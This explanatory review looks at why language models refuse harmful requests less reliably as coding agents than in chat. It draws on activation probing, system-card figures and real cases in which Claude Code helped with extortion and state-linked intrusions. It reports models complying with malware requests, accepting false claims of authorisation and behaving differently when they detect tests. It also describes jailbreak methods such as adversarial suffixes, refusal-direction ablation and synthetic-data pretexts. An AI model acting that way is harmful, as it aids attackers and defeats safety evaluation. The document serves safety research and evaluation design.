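A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and the next layer adjusts them. The activations for the last token of the prompt are especially informative, because the model uses them to choose the first token of its reply.

To find out whether these numbers carry information about harm, researchers compute the average activations for harmful requests, $\mu_H$, and for harmless ones, $\mu_B$. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the harm direction $r$. A new request with activations $x$ then gets a harm reading $s$:

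$$r = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_B}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_B \rVert}, \qquad s = x \cdot r.$$

Suppose each list had only two numbers instead of thousands. If harmful requests average (4, 3) and harmless ones average (1, −1), the difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by that length gives the harm direction, (0.6, 0.8). A new request with activations (3, 2) gets a reading of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. This is closer to the harmful average's reading of 4.8 than to the harmless average's −0.2, so the new request looks harmful.

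Rodríguez and colleagues computed one harm direction from chat prompts and another from prompts with tools, then tested each on requests not used to compute it. They report the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request gets a higher reading than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The chat direction scored 0.81–0.95 on chat prompts and 0.76–0.91 on prompts with tools. The tool direction scored 0.73–0.94 on chat prompts and 0.74–0.92 on prompts with tools.

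The model's activations therefore still indicated whether a request was harmful when tools were present, though usually a little less clearly. This doesn't show that the model uses that information. Harmful requests contain different words from harmless ones, and a model could encode a request's topic without treating it as a reason to refuse.

Models also encode harm somewhat differently in the two settings. The harm directions for chat and tool use had a cosine similarity of 0.22 to 0.71, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. Two estimates from the same setting had a similarity of at least 0.94.

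### A higher threshold for refusing

The researchers then compared requests with the same harm reading in the two settings. In chat, the models refused most requests whatever the reading. With tools, they mostly complied at low readings and started refusing fairly abruptly once the reading passed a certain level.

In the two-number example, a model might refuse requests with readings above 1 in chat, but only those above 4 with tools. It would then refuse the request with the reading of 3.4 in chat but carry it out with tools.

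The gap was widest for requests that looked only mildly harmful. Among the third with the lowest readings, the refusal rate was between 43 and 98 percentage points lower with tools, depending on the model. The gap was much smaller among the third with the highest readings, except in Llama-3.1-8B, which complied with nearly everything when it had tools.

The exact distance between the thresholds is harder to establish. Rodríguez and colleagues define the threshold as the reading at which a model refuses half the time. In five of the eight models, the chat threshold lies below the reading of every harmful request they tested, so they know only an upper limit for it. The harm reading may also partly reflect the model's decision whether to refuse, because the researchers take it just before the reply begins and the harm direction nearly coincides with the direction that separates refused requests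 from fulfilled ones. They would have preferred to use that refusal direction, but most models complied too rarely in chat for them to estimate it.

Most requests got a lower harm reading when tools were present. However, the activations moved about as far along randomly chosen directions, so tools seem to shift the activations in general rather than suppress the harm signal specifically. Even at equal harm readings, the models refused less often with tools.

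The higher threshold fits the competing objectives explanation fairly well. If having tools pushes a model towards acting, only a strong sign of harm will make it refuse, and mildly harmful requests will be the first it fulfils. The higher threshold does not fit the simplest version of mismatched generalisation, which predicts that the model fails to register the harm at all.

### Different neurons and more fragile refusals

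The harm reading is a sum of contributions from many neurons, the individual units inside a layer. Rodríguez and colleagues identified two groups of late-layer neurons, those that contributed more to the reading in chat and those that contributed more with tools. They disabled each group by fixing its activity at the average for harmless requests.

In seven of the eight models, disabling the chat group of neurons reduced the chat reading more than disabling the tool group or randomly chosen neurons of similar importance did. Likewise, disabling the tool group reduced the tool reading the most. The exception was gpt-oss-20b, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The same experiment on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, gave inconsistent results.

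Cartagena and Teixeira had guessed that tool calls pass through partly separate internal pathways that safety training didn't target. The neuron results support that guess only weakly, because the experiment measured changes in the harm reading, not in refusals. It shows that the model uses different neurons to represent harm in the two settings, but not whether those neurons determine what the model does.

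Refusals with tools were also easier to break. The researchers selected requests that a model refused in both settings, then gradually removed the part of the activations that lies along a refusal direction. Tool refusals failed first wherever both kinds failed measurably. In another test, the researchers used an automated search to find meaningless text that would break a refusal when added to the request. With the same search budget in both settings, the search broke all the tool refusals tested in Llama-3.1-70B and none of the chat refusals. It broke 25% of tool refusals and no chat refusals in Gemma-4-31B, and 100% of tool refusals and 92% of chat refusals in Ministral-3-8B.

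The search covered only 8–12 requests per model, so the percentages are rough. Its target was also different in the two settings, a compliant opening phrase in chat and the harmful call itself with tools. One target may be easier to reach than the other, but that probably doesn't fully explain differences as large as Llama-3.1-70B's.

Most of the models in these measurements had their reasoning mode switched off. Reasoning before acting might help a model apply its knowledge of harm more consistently, or it might lead the model to justify acting, as it did with Claude.

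### What the format of tool definitions does

Harnesses usually describe tools to a model in JSON, which Wei and colleagues listed among the formats that safety training neglects. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this format. They took 400 harmful requests, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 make each one harmless with minimal changes, and checked the rewrites by hand. Because the two requests in each pair are so similar, a difference in topic is less likely to be mistaken for a difference in harm.

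Researchers used chat prompts to compute a direction in the model's activations, then used that direction to separate harmful from harmless requests as they added the parts of the agent prompt one at a time.

| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Role description added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Instructions for using tools added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
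| Tool definitions added, in JSON | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same definitions in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| JSON definitions with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

(All figures are AUROCs.)

The tool definitions caused the largest drop in every model. Rewriting them as plain text, with the same tool names and explanations, recovered most of the loss. Keeping the JSON layout but replacing the meaningful words with invented ones recovered very little. A chat prompt padded to the length of the full agent prompt scored 0.867 or higher, so length doesn't explain the drop. Pan and colleagues also shifted the model's activations in the opposite direction to the change produced by the JSON layout, and the model moved from harmful tool calls towards refusals.

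This is the strongest internal evidence for mismatched generalisation, because the format mattered much more than the content. For the two models tested in both this study and the KU Leuven study, the harm signal was weaker with tools but still well above chance. Pan and colleagues describe the signal as degraded, whereas Rodríguez and colleagues, in the KU Leuven study, describe it as preserved. For Llama-3.1-8B, the chat direction's AUROC fell from 0.927 to 0.740 in the study by Pan and colleagues and from 0.947 to 0.809 in the KU Leuven study, where the drops were smaller for both models. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 0.901 to 0.786 and from 0.943 to 0.896, respectively.

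### Whether restoring the signal restores refusals

If a weaker signal were the main cause of unsafe tool calls, restoring it should prevent most of them. Gupta and colleagues tried restoring it in the five models from their behavioural study. Their "refusal direction" is the same kind of quantity as the harm direction above, because they compute it from harmful and harmless requests.

The reading along this direction fell when tools were present in four of the five models, and a low reading predicted an unsafe call in all five (AUROC 0.76–0.86). The researchers then replaced the reading in each tool run with the one from the matching chat prompt. This reversed 13% of unsafe calls in Llama 3.1 70B, 20% in Mistral 7B, 24% in Qwen3-14B and 34% in Command R 7B.

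Gemma 3 27B was the exception at 90%, though it made few unsafe calls to begin with. In nearly all of its reversals, it made no tool call, which was also the more common outcome in the other models. When a model still called a tool after the change, the call was unsafe at least 80% of the time. The direction seems to influence whether a model calls a tool more than whether the call is safe.

Restoring one direction at one layer is a crude fix, so the remaining unsafe calls could still come from a harm signal stored elsewhere. Removing the direction lowered chat refusals in Command R from 68% to 33%, but raised them in Qwen3 from 78% to 94%, the opposite of what the direction's name implies. Even so, restoring the signal had little effect in most models, which supports the view that much of the problem lies in how a model responds to harm it has detected.

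### Harm stays readable after harmful fine-tuning

A model can stop refusing nearly all harmful requests while harm remains easy to detect from its activations. Tian, Li and colleagues showed this in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (November 2026). They took three models used for coding and fine-tuned them on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. On the cybersecurity part of HarmBench, the attack success rate rose from 8% to 98% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, from 25% to 97% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 31% to 97% for Llama-3.2-3B.

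The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests using the activations at the end of the prompt. In the later layers, AUROC was above 0.97 for all three fine-tuned models, about the same as before fine-tuning. They trained separate classifiers before and after fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that the original safety mechanism was unchanged. Across the five models in their wider experiment, the harm direction had turned by an average of 54 degrees.

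These models had no tools, and their weights changed, whereas the KU Leuven models kept the same weights in both settings. The comparison still limits what a readable harm signal can prove. The signal in the tool experiments is consistent with competing objectives, which predicts that a model will often register harm and comply anyway. But the signal also persists after training meant only to produce harmful answers. It may persist in almost any model that can still understand the request, including one whose safety training failed to cover a new format.

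Another reason to be careful with activations measured just before a reply begins is that they may look safe even when the whole reply isn't. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder on a different harmful dataset and looked at 32 requests for which the model had at least a 90% chance of opening its reply with a refusal. For 22 of them, it went on to produce harmful content. The same could happen in a coding agent that declines at first and calls a tool later.

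### Where in training the gap could arise

The KU Leuven experiments can't show whether the gap comes from pretraining, safety training, tool-use training or some combination. Pan and colleagues suggest that it comes from tool-use training, because the examples repeatedly pair JSON tool definitions with taking action. A model could learn from this to treat the definitions as a cue to act, even if every example is harmless.

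Hahm, Min and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025). They fine-tuned models from 2024 on ordinary agent tasks and measured how the models handled harmful tasks before and after. The table gives the results on RedCode's risky coding operations.

| Model | Refused before | Refused after | Carried out before | Carried out after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
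| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 3% | 43% | 66% |
| GLM-4-9B | 14% | 1% | 63% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 3% | 58% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 37% | 30% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20% | 3% | 50% | 78% |

Every model refused less after the fine-tuning, although the training data contained no harmful examples. The test format was the same before and after, so an unfamiliar format can't explain the change. The result fits the competing-objectives explanation better, since the new training rewarded finishing tasks and did nothing to maintain refusals. But most of these models already refused few requests before the fine-tuning, so it mostly worsened an existing weakness.

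Models also carry out more harmful tasks partly because they become more skilled. On 63 harmful web tasks, fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusals from 2 to 8 and its completions from 9 to 36. The number it neither refused nor completed fell from 52 to 19. Qwen had mainly become better at using a browser, so the number of completed tasks alone is a poor measure of its willingness to refuse.

Hahm and colleagues found a pattern in the fine-tuned Llama agent like the one in the KU Leuven study. A classifier trained on chat requests gave high harm scores at phrases such as "hacking tools", but a low score at the last token before the reply. When the researchers added the classifier's harm direction to the activations at that token, the agent refused 96% of the harmful web tasks. The fine-tuned model evidently still contained the information about harm, but that information no longer influenced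 the start of the reply enough to cause a refusal.

Reinforcement learning can weaken refusals in a way that ordinary tests miss. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to answer factual questions with a search tool. The reward depended on the final answer and the correct output format. After training, the models scored about as well as before on refusing harmful requests (92.5 against 91.8 out of 100 for Qwen, and 97.1 against 96.2 for Llama). They often handled these requests by searching for something harmless, such as the legal consequences of a crime.

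The difference appeared when the researchers made the models search before they could refuse. The original models often still chose a safe query, while the models trained with reinforcement learning tended to issue a series of harmful ones, and their queries scored up to about 70% lower on safety. Yang and colleagues attribute this to competing objectives, because the reward favours queries that closely match the request, while the earlier training favoured steering away from harm. Measurements during training support this explanation, as accuracy on questions rose while the safety of the searches fell.

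Yang and colleagues also found a direction in the activations that controls how safe the model's search queries are. In Qwen, it was almost at right angles to the refusal direction. Adjusting the refusal direction mainly changed the refusal text and left the queries as they were. This is more direct evidence than the neuron experiment that a model's text and its tool use can be controlled separately, though so far only for search.

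Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how its work is scored, may also weaken refusals. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) linked it to wider misalignment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) followed up on that work. If this kind of misalignment makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests, reinforcement learning on coding tasks could have this effect even when all the tasks are harmless.

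However, later training doesn't always undo safety. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested four safety-trained models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools, in which the danger comes from careless actions and not from a malicious user. The models already behaved unsafely as agents before any further training for helpfulness, so the researchers first gave them safety training on the agent tasks themselves. The models kept 84% of the resulting safety improvement after they were then trained to be helpful.

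This favours mismatched generalisation as the explanation. The models' earlier safety training had not carried over to agent tasks, while training in that setting worked and its effects mostly lasted. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) gives the same explanation for models that refuse harmful requests in chat but carry them out when they control a robot, though it doesn't test it directly.

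Both hypotheses may be true, with safety training leaving refusals weak in the tool format and later training that rewards completed tasks weakening them further. To test this, researchers could run the five KU Leuven conditions on versions of one open model saved after pretraining, safety training and tool-use training. Poor coverage of the tool format in safety training is the more likely cause if the gap is already wide after that stage, and the reward for completing tasks is more likely if the gap appears only during tool-use training.

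## What AI developers report about their own coding agents

Developers can study saved versions of a model from during its training and records of how customers use it, which outside researchers mostly can't. They publish some of their findings in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests. Anthropic tests its models both in chat and in its coding agent, Claude Code, so its cards provide direct evidence about the refusal gap. The results cover only Anthropic's models. Refusal rates could be higher or lower for OpenAI's and Google's models, which have had different safety training and often run in different harnesses.

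### Misuse through a graphical interface

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, describes a weakness much like the one Kumar and Maple found in Copilot five months later. The company looks for misuse with an automated audit, in which a version of Claude Opus 4.5 without harmlessness training plays the user, tries to elicit bad behaviour from the model under test, and scores the result. Each model goes through about 2,400 of these investigations.

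In a small pilot outside that main set, the auditor could also give the model a sandboxed computer with a graphical user interface (GUI) and software that included a word processor and a spreadsheet program. The pilot found some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. In one case, Opus 4.6 put detailed instructions for producing mustard gas into a spreadsheet. In another, it helped with the accounts of what was strongly implied to be a criminal gang. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training was probably less effective in GUI settings. The earlier Opus 4.5 behaved similarly in the same environment.

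The finding is notable because a developer reported it about its own model, but the evidence is only a few cases from a pilot, with no rates. The auditor also adapted to the model's replies, so the GUI and text conversations didn't contain the same requests. The company inferred its conclusion about training from the model's behaviour and didn't test it by training a second model differently.

Anthropic also gave Opus 4.5 access to internal reports on Opus 4.6 and asked for an overall assessment. Opus 4.5 wrote that the newer model had learned to refuse harmful requests in conversation but hadn't fully generalised this to agentic tool use, which restates the mismatched generalisation hypothesis. The company found the assessment "largely fair" but added that it doesn't trust Claude as an independent authority on such questions. Since Opus 4.5 was summarising the company's own findings, its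 assessment adds little evidence.

Another result on the same card looks more like the study by Wu and colleagues, in which models wrote harmful text because a task required it. Staff who reviewed the transcripts that scored highest for misuse found that the auditor could often trick Opus 4.6 into writing hateful posts for fake grassroots campaigns by describing them as synthetic data for hate-speech classifiers. In Wu and colleagues' test, the model mostly refused requests that stated a purpose but included no unfinished program. Opus 4.6 may be easier to persuade than that model, or the auditor may have succeeded because it tried repeatedly.

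### The Claude Code test

Anthropic measured misuse of its coding agent by giving Opus 4.6 and three earlier models 49 malicious prompts and 61 that were dual-use or benign. The malicious prompts included requests for malware, code that floods a server with traffic, and software that monitors people without their consent. The others asked for tasks such as mapping a network, testing a website for vulnerabilities, or analysing the results of a penetration test (an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses). Anthropic ran each prompt ten times with the standard Claude Code tools.

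The harness can add what the company calls mitigations. These are extra instructions in the system prompt and a reminder, attached to the result whenever the model reads a file, to consider whether the file is malicious. The company ran the whole test without either mitigation and then with both.

| Model | Malicious refused, without | Malicious refused, with | Legitimate success, without | Legitimate success, with |
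|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.2% | 99.6% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 97.3% | 93.1% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.1% | 95.1% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.4% | 96.7% | 84.9% | 86.1% |

When the harness added two pieces of text, the refusal rate rose by between 16 and 32 percentage points. For Opus 4.6, the number of malicious runs that didn't end in a refusal fell from about 82 of 490 to 2. The models could therefore recognise that they should refuse nearly all of these requests, but often didn't refuse until the harness prompted them to. This fits competing objectives better than a failure to detect harm, though it isn't clear from the test which of the two additions caused the increase.

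The success rate on legitimate tasks rose slightly for all four models when they were warned about malicious files, even though such a warning might be expected to make them refuse more legitimate work. The extra instructions may have helped by also making it clearer which security work is acceptable.

A company that runs Haiku 4.5 in its own editor doesn't get these mitigations automatically, so the rate for its users may be closer to 69% than to 97%.

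The same card has an older test in which the models received 150 malicious coding requests, with coding tools but no additional safeguards. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 refused all of them, Opus 4.6 refused all but one, and Sonnet 4.5 refused 98.7%. Anthropic regards this test as saturated, meaning that good models now score too close to the maximum for it to show differences between them. Haiku 4.5 refused 100% of malicious requests in this test but 69% in another test of an agent with tools, also without mitigations. The tools weren't identical, but the choice of requests probably explains most of the 31-point gap, so a refusal rate for "malicious coding" is hard to interpret without knowing what the requests were.

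These figures are consistent with Haiku 4.5's complete failure in the Copilot workflow. The prompts in the company's tests seem to ask for something malicious outright, as the Copilot baselines did, and Haiku 4.5 mostly refused those baselines too. A model with a near-perfect score on such a test may still comply with a harmful request made in the middle of a long engineering session.

### Results across 2026

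By September, the malicious set had grown to 61 prompts and the test applied the Claude Code system prompt by default. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives results for four models. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), a website that summarises the cards, adds figures for later models. The table starts with the February result for Opus 4.6 with mitigations.

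| Model | Published | Malicious refused | Legitimate success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | September | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | September | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 84.3% | 98.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, retested | October | 66.6% | 88.7% |

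Anthropic's models had much lower refusal rates in October than in February, but the two sets of figures can't safely be compared because the test must have changed. Haiku 4.5 refused 96.7% of malicious requests in February, with mitigations, and 66.6% in October, and an existing model's refusal rate wouldn't fall 30 points by itself. The prompts were different, and the later version may also have left out the reminder about malicious files. On the October version, Haiku 5.5 scored 18 points higher than its predecessor. The figure for Mythos 5.1 also changed within a month, from 90.3% on its own card to 88.5% in the hub.

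Comparisons between models in the same round are safer. Each set in the September round had 610 runs, so the percentages correspond to roughly these numbers of errors:

| Model | Malicious runs not refused | Legitimate runs not successful |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 2 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 59 | 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 57 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 | 19 |

Opus 5 almost never failed a legitimate user but let through far more malicious requests than the others. Sonnet 5 let through far fewer than Opus 5 but failed more legitimate users. In Sonnet 5's system card, Anthropic reports a similar tradeoff between generations: in Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. The tradeoff isn't inevitable, since Mythos 5 let through no more malicious requests than Sonnet 5 and failed a third as many legitimate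 ones.

These differences rest on only 61 prompts, and ten runs of the same prompt are not ten independent tests. If one model always refused four of the prompts and the other never did, that alone would produce a gap of about 6.7 points, the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A different set of prompts could easily change how the models rank.

Still, there is no sign that more capable models refuse more. In the October comparison, Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 81.0% for Opus 5.5, which it describes as its most capable generally released model at the time, lower than the rates for the smaller Sonnet 5.5 (85.2%) and Haiku 5.5. The test counts only refusals, not whether the resulting code would work. A stronger model that fails to refuse is presumably more useful to an attacker, so equal refusal rates don't imply equal risk.

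For customers, however, the figures may overstate the risk because they leave out safeguards that operate outside the model. Fable 5.2 has classifiers that block high-risk security requests and pass them to an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

### Why the chat results don't give a refusal gap

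The September card also reports how the same models handle harmful requests in chat, so it is tempting to subtract one column from another.

| Model | Chat, no system prompt | Chat on claude.ai | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 94.7% | 99.5% | 90.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.3% | 98.5% | 83.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 99.2% | 90.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | 97.1% | 99.5% | 90.7% |

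(The chat columns show the share of responses judged harmless, and the last column shows the share of malicious requests refused. For the bottom row, the claude.ai figure comes from Fable 5 and the others from Mythos 5.)

The coding agent differs from chat without a system prompt by 4 to 13 points, and from claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat product, by 8 to 15. All the differences suggest weaker refusals in the coding agent, but none comes from a paired test.

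The most serious problem is that the requests differ. The chat prompts cover 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy in seven languages, while the Claude Code prompts are all about computer security. An average over 16 areas can hide a very poor result in one of them. Suppose that computer security were one of the 16 and that each area had equal weight. Opus 5's overall rate of 96.3% without a system prompt leaves an average shortfall of 3.66 points, which could come entirely from one area:

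$$100 - 16 \times 3.66 \approx 41.$$

Opus 5 might then handle as few as 41% of security requests safely in chat, which would make the coding agent the safer setting. Nothing suggests the true figure is anywhere near that low. But the published average is compatible with Opus 5 refusing security requests much more often in chat, equally often in both settings, or more often in the coding agent.

The tests also differ in what counts as a pass. In Claude Code the model has to refuse, but a chat response passes if it doesn't help with the requested harm, even if it safely answers part of the request. This makes the chat figures look better than a strict refusal rate would. Anthropic also grades the chat test conservatively, which makes the figures look worse. Many of Fable 5.1's failures were answers about illegal drugs that discouraged use but included too much practical detail.

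It is also unclear which chat column to compare with Claude Code. Claude Code runs with its own system prompt, so comparing it with chat without one changes both the setting and the presence of a system prompt. Comparing it with chat under the claude.ai system prompt changes the instructions as well as the setting, because that prompt contains safety instructions written for a consumer chat product. The two chat columns can be compared fairly with each other because they use the same test set. For Fable 5.1, the claude.ai prompt reduced the share of responses not judged harmless from 5.3% to 0.5%, so part of any gap between two products may come from their system prompts.

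Anthropic's computer-use test has the same limitation. It consists of 112 harmful tasks for a model that controls a computer through a screen or a command line. Opus 4.6 refused 88.3% of these, more than the 83.2% it refused in Claude Code without mitigations. The weakness in GUI settings that the pilot revealed doesn't appear in these numbers. The models also rank differently on the two tests. In September, Opus 5 refused the most computer-use tasks of the four models (93.8%) but the fewest malicious requests in Claude Code.

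### Long conversations and suspicion of tests

Some of Anthropic's other results bear on a question from the Copilot study: whether a long session weakens refusals even without coding. Anthropic tests chat models with single requests and with longer conversations in which a simulated user gradually steers towards harm. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.7% of single harmful requests about elections, but behaved appropriately throughout only 90% of the longer conversations. On child safety, the figures were 99.9% and 84%.

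Part of this drop is arithmetic. A conversation fails if any reply in it fails, so even a constant error rate adds up. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of being inappropriate, the chance of getting through ten replies without a failure would be

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90.$$

That alone would be enough to reproduce the result for elections. But policy experts who read the transcripts also saw the model relax limits it had already set and start helping before it had established what the user wanted. Anthropic also examined conversations from the Claude website and app that users had rated or classifiers had flagged, and found that the model's limits eroded gradually over a long conversation far more often than unwanted material appeared in the early turns. Because these effects occurred without a coding agent, conversation length probably contributed to the Copilot result, although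 the change there is much larger than any in Anthropic's chat tests.

All these figures may be somewhat too favourable, because models can often detect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of Opus 4.6 for Anthropic. When given two conversations, one of them an evaluation, the model identified the evaluation 80% of the time. It mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, so its text is a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. Anthropic's experiments, which suppressed the internal signs of this awareness, suggested that the awareness makes the model modestly less likely to cooperate with misuse than in real use.

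Models appear to be growing more suspicious that they are being evaluated. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic considers their behaviour in real settings harder to predict as a result. The suspicion could distort comparisons of refusal rates if it is stronger in chat than in coding agents. A blunt request for malware in an empty chat window looks like a test, while the same request in a large, untidy project may look like real work. If so, the model would refuse more often in chat because it suspected a test, and the measured gap would partly reflect how realistic each setting was.

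### Criminal and state-linked misuse of Claude Code

Cases of real misuse avoid that difficulty because the people involved are not running a test. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude Code for data theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and developed a classifier to detect similar activity.

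In November 2025 Anthropic reported a larger operation, which it had first noticed in mid-September and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. The operators had told the model that it was doing legitimate defensive security testing.

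Both cases involve models from 2025, but false claims of permission still seem to work to some extent. In its automated audit in September 2026, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. Such claims are particularly hard for a coding agent to judge, because attackers and authorised testers ask it to run many of the same commands.

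These reports show that determined people have obtained serious help from a coding agent despite its safety training. They don't give a refusal rate, because they count victims rather than requests. Claude may have refused these operators many times or hardly at all before it complied. The reports also cover only the operations Anthropic noticed.

These reports also don't show that the same people would have met more refusals in chat. Attackers can tell a false story about security testing there too. They have a good reason to choose Claude Code whatever its refusal rate, because it can run commands and a chat assistant mostly can't. Misuse would therefore concentrate in the coding agent even if the model refused equally often in both settings. Anthropic could count refused and fulfilled requests in each product's records, but people probably ask coding agents and chat assistants for different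 things, so the two rates still wouldn't be comparable.

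## How to test one model in chat and in a coding agent

A developer or outside evaluator can avoid the main problem with Anthropic's figures by giving the model the same requests in chat and in the coding agent. This paired test measures the size of the gap between the two. To find out where the gap comes from, the evaluator also needs to test conditions in between.

### A ladder of conditions

Each condition below keeps what the previous one had and adds something.

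| Condition | What it adds | What a fall in refusals at this step suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | The request alone | (starting point) |
| Chat with code | The project's files, pasted in as text | Surrounding code makes the request look routine |
| Equally long chat | Earlier discussion of the project, until the chat is as long as an agent session | Length weakens refusals |
| Tools visible | Tool definitions, though the model must still answer in prose | The tool format matters |
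| Full agent | Working tools and a loop that runs until the model stops | Acting, or pressure to finish, matters |

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* has the nearest published design. It tested the effect of seeing tools separately from the effect of being told to use them, but it did not test the effects of pasted code or length. The Copilot study's file and code-edit baselines are also steps of this kind, but none matched the length of the full workflow.

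Context length needs its own test condition because its effect is hard to predict. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that as the context grew to 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate as an agent rose from about 5% to 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10%. An evaluator who compared a short chat with a long agent session could mistake either change for an effect of the tools.

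The system prompt should stay the same throughout, which is difficult because products' own prompts differ. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the system prompts of eleven coding agents, including Claude Code, and found no instruction to refuse harmful requests in any of them. Chat products often have such instructions, and Anthropic added some to Claude Code for part of its February test. It is best to write one neutral prompt that makes sense in all five conditions, and to run each product's own prompt as a separate comparison. The stated purpose should also stay the same, so if the agent's task gives a reason for wanting the content, the chat conditions should give it too.

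The last step still combines working tools with a loop. An evaluator can tell their effects apart by scoring the model's first action as well as the whole task. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested agents that operate phones and found markedly higher refusal rates over a whole task than at the first step, because some agents started the task and refused partway through.

Each harmful request also needs a matching legitimate task with similar files, tools and length. If the model also refuses fewer legitimate tasks in the agent than in chat, it may be less likely to refuse any request there, rather than worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The legitimate tasks also show whether the agent can do this kind of work.

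### How much the harness changes safety scores

Test results from one harness may not apply to another. Studies that keep the model fixed and vary the harness disagree about how much it affects the results.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six models the same questions directly and through three simple harnesses, and scored 60,112 responses. One harness let the model reason in steps and use a few simple tools. Another had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. These two each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin Gringras had set beforehand for differences too small to matter. The third harness split each question into parts and lowered the share by 7.3 points. But the splitting step usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so in most calls the model was answering a different question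 from the original. At least part of the fall is therefore probably a measurement problem.

The effects in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* are far larger. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 2% of plainly worded chemistry requests on its own and to 72% inside a harness called DrugAgent. In another harness, STELLA, the rate stayed at 2%. DrugAgent raised the rate by 46 percentage points for GPT-5.5, by 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna and not at all for GPT-6-Luna, so later models may be more resistant, at least to plainly worded requests. But under the adaptive PAIR attack, every harness raised GPT-6-Luna's rate, from 2% to between 8% and 30%.

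The two results are compatible. Only 125 of Gringras's 2,617 questions asked for something that a model should refuse, while the rest tested properties such as bias, truthfulness and flattery. The tools in that study were a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, none of which helps anyone do harm. The chemistry harnesses, by contrast, were built for the kind of work that the harmful requests required, just as coding agents are built for the kind of work that writing malware requires. The small average effects that Gringras found are therefore weak evidence that harnesses don't affect refusals.

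An average can also hide changes that cancel out. On the same questions about flattery, the splitting harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Something similar happened when Saha and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in two harnesses on JAWS-Bench's empty workspace:

| Requests | OpenHands | SWE-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| With a malicious keyword | 15.0% | 28.8% |
| Without one | 49.0% | 33.3% |
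| All | 32.0% | 31.3% |

(The figures are attack success rates.)

The totals are almost equal, but the harnesses failed on different requests. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) describes the same pattern in tests of ability, where a harness can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. It recommends testing with several harnesses to support any claim about the model itself. A developer who only wants to know whether one product is safe can test the model in that product's harness alone.

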